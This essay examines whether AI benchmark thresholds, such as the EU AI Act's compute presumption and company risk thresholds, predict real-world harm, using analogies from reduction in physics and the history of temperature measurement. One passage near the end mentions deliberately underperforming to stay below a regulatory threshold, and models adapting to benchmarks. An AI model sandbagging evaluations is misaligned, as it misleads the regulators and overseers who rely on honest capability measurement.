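The 35% line might instead be a decision about which models need safeguards. Suppose eight models released in a year score at least 35%, three of them score at least 45%, and safeguards cost users $40 million per model. Lowering the line from 45% to 35% adds five models and $200 million in costs, so it is worthwhile if the safeguards prevent more than $200 million of harm from those five. The official needs facts about harm to judge whether the decision is wise, but the decision can't be true or false. If her colleagues moved the line to 45%, her model would no longer count as high-risk, even though no one had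 learned anything new about it.

A threshold can be a useful convention even if it predicts danger poorly. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends reserving the more expensive safety tests for models that reach a set level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a cheap test flags those 5 along with 35 harmless ones, then treating every flagged model as dangerous would be wrong for 35 of the 40. But the test would still work very well as a filter, because 60 models would skip the expensive tests and none of them would be dangerous.

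Companies also gain from sharing a threshold, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that developers have set their thresholds ad hoc, and that a company with weaker thresholds puts pressure on its competitors to weaken theirs. They propose a common minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it. They also point out that current thresholds differ in kind. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's, even if the two companies agreed about its abilities.

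Finally, the rule might be a prediction, for instance that publicly releasing any model that scores at least 35% will cause at least $1 billion of extra damage a year. This could be false, so it needs evidence about damage. Anterola and colleagues try to turn company thresholds into such predictions. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1% would add about $5 billion a year, or between $1 billion and $10 billion across that range.

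But nobody has measured the 1%. Anterola and colleagues say that their attack volumes, success rates and adjustments for different kinds of release are their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel accepted that a bridge law can start out as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The cyber estimates seem to be hypotheses of this kind, provided nobody quotes them as results.

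### How a convention can pass for a finding

The European Union's AI Act classifies some general-purpose AI models as having "systemic risk", partly through a threshold that people could easily misread. According to the copy of Article 51 published by ai-act-law.eu, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

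In *Recital 111* of the AI Act's preamble (AI Act Service Desk), lawmakers describe the computation threshold as an initial one that should change as technology does, which makes it sound like a convention. But they add that thresholds and benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of systemic risk, which is an empirical requirement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that computation alone could meet that requirement. Some models trained with a lot of computation may be of little concern, some trained with much less could be dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. The paper recommends the threshold only as an initial filter.

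Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose using benchmarks to identify high-impact capabilities. They combine a model's scores on several general tests, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, into one number. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. The enforcement authority sets the threshold by choosing a reference model in light of legal, policy and risk considerations.

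As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 80, 60, 70 and 90 on four tests with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Its combined score is 74. The reference model scored 72, so the authority announces that the new model has systemic risk. Nobody measured any harm to reach this result, though a lot of careful measurement went into it and a newspaper might well report that scientists have found the model dangerous. The weights depend only on how scores vary between models, and the authority chose the threshold, so the result would be the same even if no AI model had ever hurt anyone. If the reference model had scored 76, the same model would not have counted as having systemic risk.

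The proposal is meant to find highly capable models, so this isn't a fault in it. But the classification isn't evidence that those models do more harm.

To get such evidence, researchers would have to compare the harm done by models on either side of the line, but the classification can itself change how much harm those models do. Suppose that, without safeguards, each model above the line would cause ten serious incidents a year and each model below it two. If the classification leads developers to add safeguards that prevent 90% of incidents from models above the line, each of those models will cause only one. The incident records alone would then suggest that more capable models are safer. Effective safeguards will therefore make the prediction that models above the line are more dangerous look wrong, unless researchers can estimate what would have happened without them.

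### Where the comparison with physics holds

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues argued that a one-way conditional is enough for a reduction. An inability argument also needs only a one-way link. But the reply from Esfeld and colleagues applies here too. Just as neuroscientists can't rule out an unknown brain state that produces pain, evaluators can't rule out a model that makes the attack possible by a route their benchmark doesn't cover.

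Two models can both score 40% on a benchmark by solving quite different tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a way to keep the information that a single score loses. Researchers profile a model on 18 separate capabilities, then predict how it will do on a new task by comparing the profile with the task's demands.

Harms are multiply realizable too. For example, an attacker might get into a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two methods succeed independently, Anterola and colleagues give his overall chance as

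p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ is the chance that phishing works and p₂ the chance that exploiting a flaw works. With p₁ at 30% and p₂ at 20%, he gets in 44% of the time. If the official learned that his AI model was useless at finding flaws, and that he couldn't find any himself, she could lower her estimate only to 30%.

Lewis and Kim answered multiple realizability with local reductions, such as one for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses. The equivalent for AI is a separate mapping for each threat model. Suppose a rise in the benchmark score from 40% to 60% raises the success rate of a ransomware gang's attacks from 5% to 10% but leaves that of invoice fraud at 20%. If half of all attempts are of each kind, the overall success rate rises by one fifth, from 12.5% to 15%. This greatly understates the increase for a hospital worried about ransomware, where the rate doubles,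 and suggests an increase to a company worried about invoice fraud when there is none. Even the overall figure would become wrong if criminals switched from one kind of attack to the other.

A mapping can be too local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a local reduction could apply to a single individual, or even to particular conditions within that individual. A mapping for one gang and one victim would be very precise, but nobody could test it, because the attack would happen at most once. A threat model should probably be narrow enough that the same few steps limit success in every case, and broad enough that there are cases to count.

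Esfeld and colleagues objected that local links destroy psychology's ability to treat pain as one thing. The loss is smaller for AI because many harms can be measured in the same unit. The official can add the dollars lost to ransomware and fraud, much as Anterola and colleagues sum expected harm over different attack pathways. She has to watch for criminals who switch between the two, or she will count them twice. She also can't add deaths to dollars without choosing a dollar value for each death.

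Lorenzetti's functionalist answer to the justification gap suggests a way to choose test tasks. Evaluators could define a step in an attack by its role, such as using control of one computer to gain control of another without setting off an alarm. They would then look for a test task that requires a model to do this against similar obstacles.

Researchers could check whether a test task matches the real attack step it represents by changing the obstacles in both. If a new alarm system cuts the success rate of authorised attacks on real networks from 30% to 10%, adding the same system to the test should cut the model's success rate by about two thirds. If the test score barely changes, the task leaves out something important about the real step.

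A mathematics benchmark might today predict hacking success as well as a task that plays the same causal role as a step in the attack, since capable models tend to be good at both mathematics and hacking. But a developer could train a model to be better at mathematics without making it better at hacking, and the benchmark's prediction would then fail. A prediction based on the task is much less likely to fail in this way, because a model that improves at the task has probably improved at the step.

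### Where the comparison breaks down

Physicists could work out the bridge law because they had a well-tested theory on each side of it, but evaluators have no established theory on either side.

On measuring ability, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlines a theory it calls "prospective" and only hypothesizes that AI systems have stable underlying attributes to measure. Yu and colleagues contrast safety benchmarks with temperature scales, which rest on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Only 79 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed base their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or social standards. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

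There are no established laws of AI-caused harm either. The formula that multiplies attackers, attempts, success rates and damage per success isn't one, because it can't be false if each figure is the right average. Damage per success, for instance, is the total damage divided by the number of successes. The gas law could have been false, so experimenters had to test it. The official therefore can't solve for a mapping as physicists solved for the bridge law, and can only use the formula to organise what she has learned in other ways.

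A mapping has to meet a lower standard than a bridge law in one respect, because it must predict harm but doesn't have to explain it. Kim objected that a bridge law leaves the connection between pain and a brain state unexplained. The official could accept an unexplained mapping if its predictions kept coming true, just as an insurer can charge young drivers more without knowing why they crash more often. An explanation would still help her notice when the mapping was about to fail.

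The official does need a correlation with harm, however, not only with another test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that Epoch's index of AI capabilities was highly correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Nobody has a settled explanation for the correlation. Both are measures of ability, and Epoch AI accepts that the link from its index to real-world impact still needs clarifying. Their agreement makes the official more confident about what models can do, but she can't infer from it how much harm follows.

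A bigger difference is that mappings go out of date, whereas a gas at a given temperature has the same mean kinetic energy now as it had in Regnault's laboratory. Yu and colleagues' mapping depends on several facts that can change. In one benchmark, 0.6% of attempts to trick GPT-4 Turbo into violating copyright succeeded. They multiply this rate by the share of requests that use such tricks, the number of requests a year, the share of alleged infringements that reach court and the typical damages. The result is very roughly $10,000 a year for a service with 1,000 daily users. Only the 0.6% depends on the model. If copyright holders sued ten times as often, the same score would imply about $100,000 a year.

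In another illustration, Yu and colleagues compared two AI models that gave teenagers inadequate answers about suicide attempts equally often, in 12.5% of cases. They estimated that one model had about 14 times the potential harm of the other, largely because far more teenagers used it.

Measuring a model can also change later models, which doesn't happen when we measure a gas. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks become part of what training rewards, so models quickly adapt to the tests. It concludes that this makes measurement "inherently unstable", though still useful. A developer could also hold back its model's performance to stay below a threshold, and Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss measures to prevent this.

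### Whether successive correction could work

People began to measure temperature before they had an established theory of heat, so Chang's history may be a better guide for evaluators than Nagel's account of reduction. As *Digital Sand* (2020) summarises Chang's history, the fixed boiling point was the result of a long series of experiments, and the process required only a relative ordering of measurements.

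Evaluators can often rank models by risk. The official could begin by claiming only that models with higher scores help attackers more. The ten firms could then rank several models by how well they attack defended networks. If the two rankings disagreed, she would trust the one from the networks, as people came to trust thermometers over their hands, and ask the evaluators to correct the benchmark. She would assign amounts of harm to the scores only once she had records to support them. Until then, the benchmark could still be one source of evidence among several. *Digital Sand* describes engineers who monitor the sand in the flow from wells. They never trusted a sensor reading alone, but the sensor became useful in their monitoring once they compared it with other evidence.

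For Chang's experimenters, though, a bad thermometer might spoil an afternoon's work, and they could build another. The official can't let an attack that would kill thousands of people happen to find out whether her mapping is wrong about it. She would have to correct the mapping using ordinary intrusions, failed attempts, authorised attacks and trials of single steps.

This works only if the same steps limit both small and large attacks. Suppose records of 1,000 attempted intrusions show that criminals with a new model get into networks twice as often as before. If getting in was also the main obstacle for people who want to cause a blackout, the official should expect the risk of a blackout to rise. If those people could already get in and lacked only knowledge of the grid's control equipment, the 1,000 cases should hardly change her estimate.

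Correction also takes time. Mercury stayed the same while generations of experimenters studied it, but Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating their method every six months to keep up with AI. If researchers need two years to collect good records of harm, the method will have been updated four times before they can first correct it. Evaluators could reduce this problem by running each new version of a test on a few older models whose effects they already know. Without that check, they might mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

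Until the corrections arrive, the official has to limit the harm a wrong mapping could cause, for instance by allowing only the ten firms to use the model.

If a harm has never happened, correcting the mapping may never produce a well-tested prediction. The official would still have to set a threshold, and it would be partly a convention, no matter how much measurement went into the scores. She could defend it by comparing the consequences of setting it too low with those of setting it too high, and she should tell the public that she chose it.
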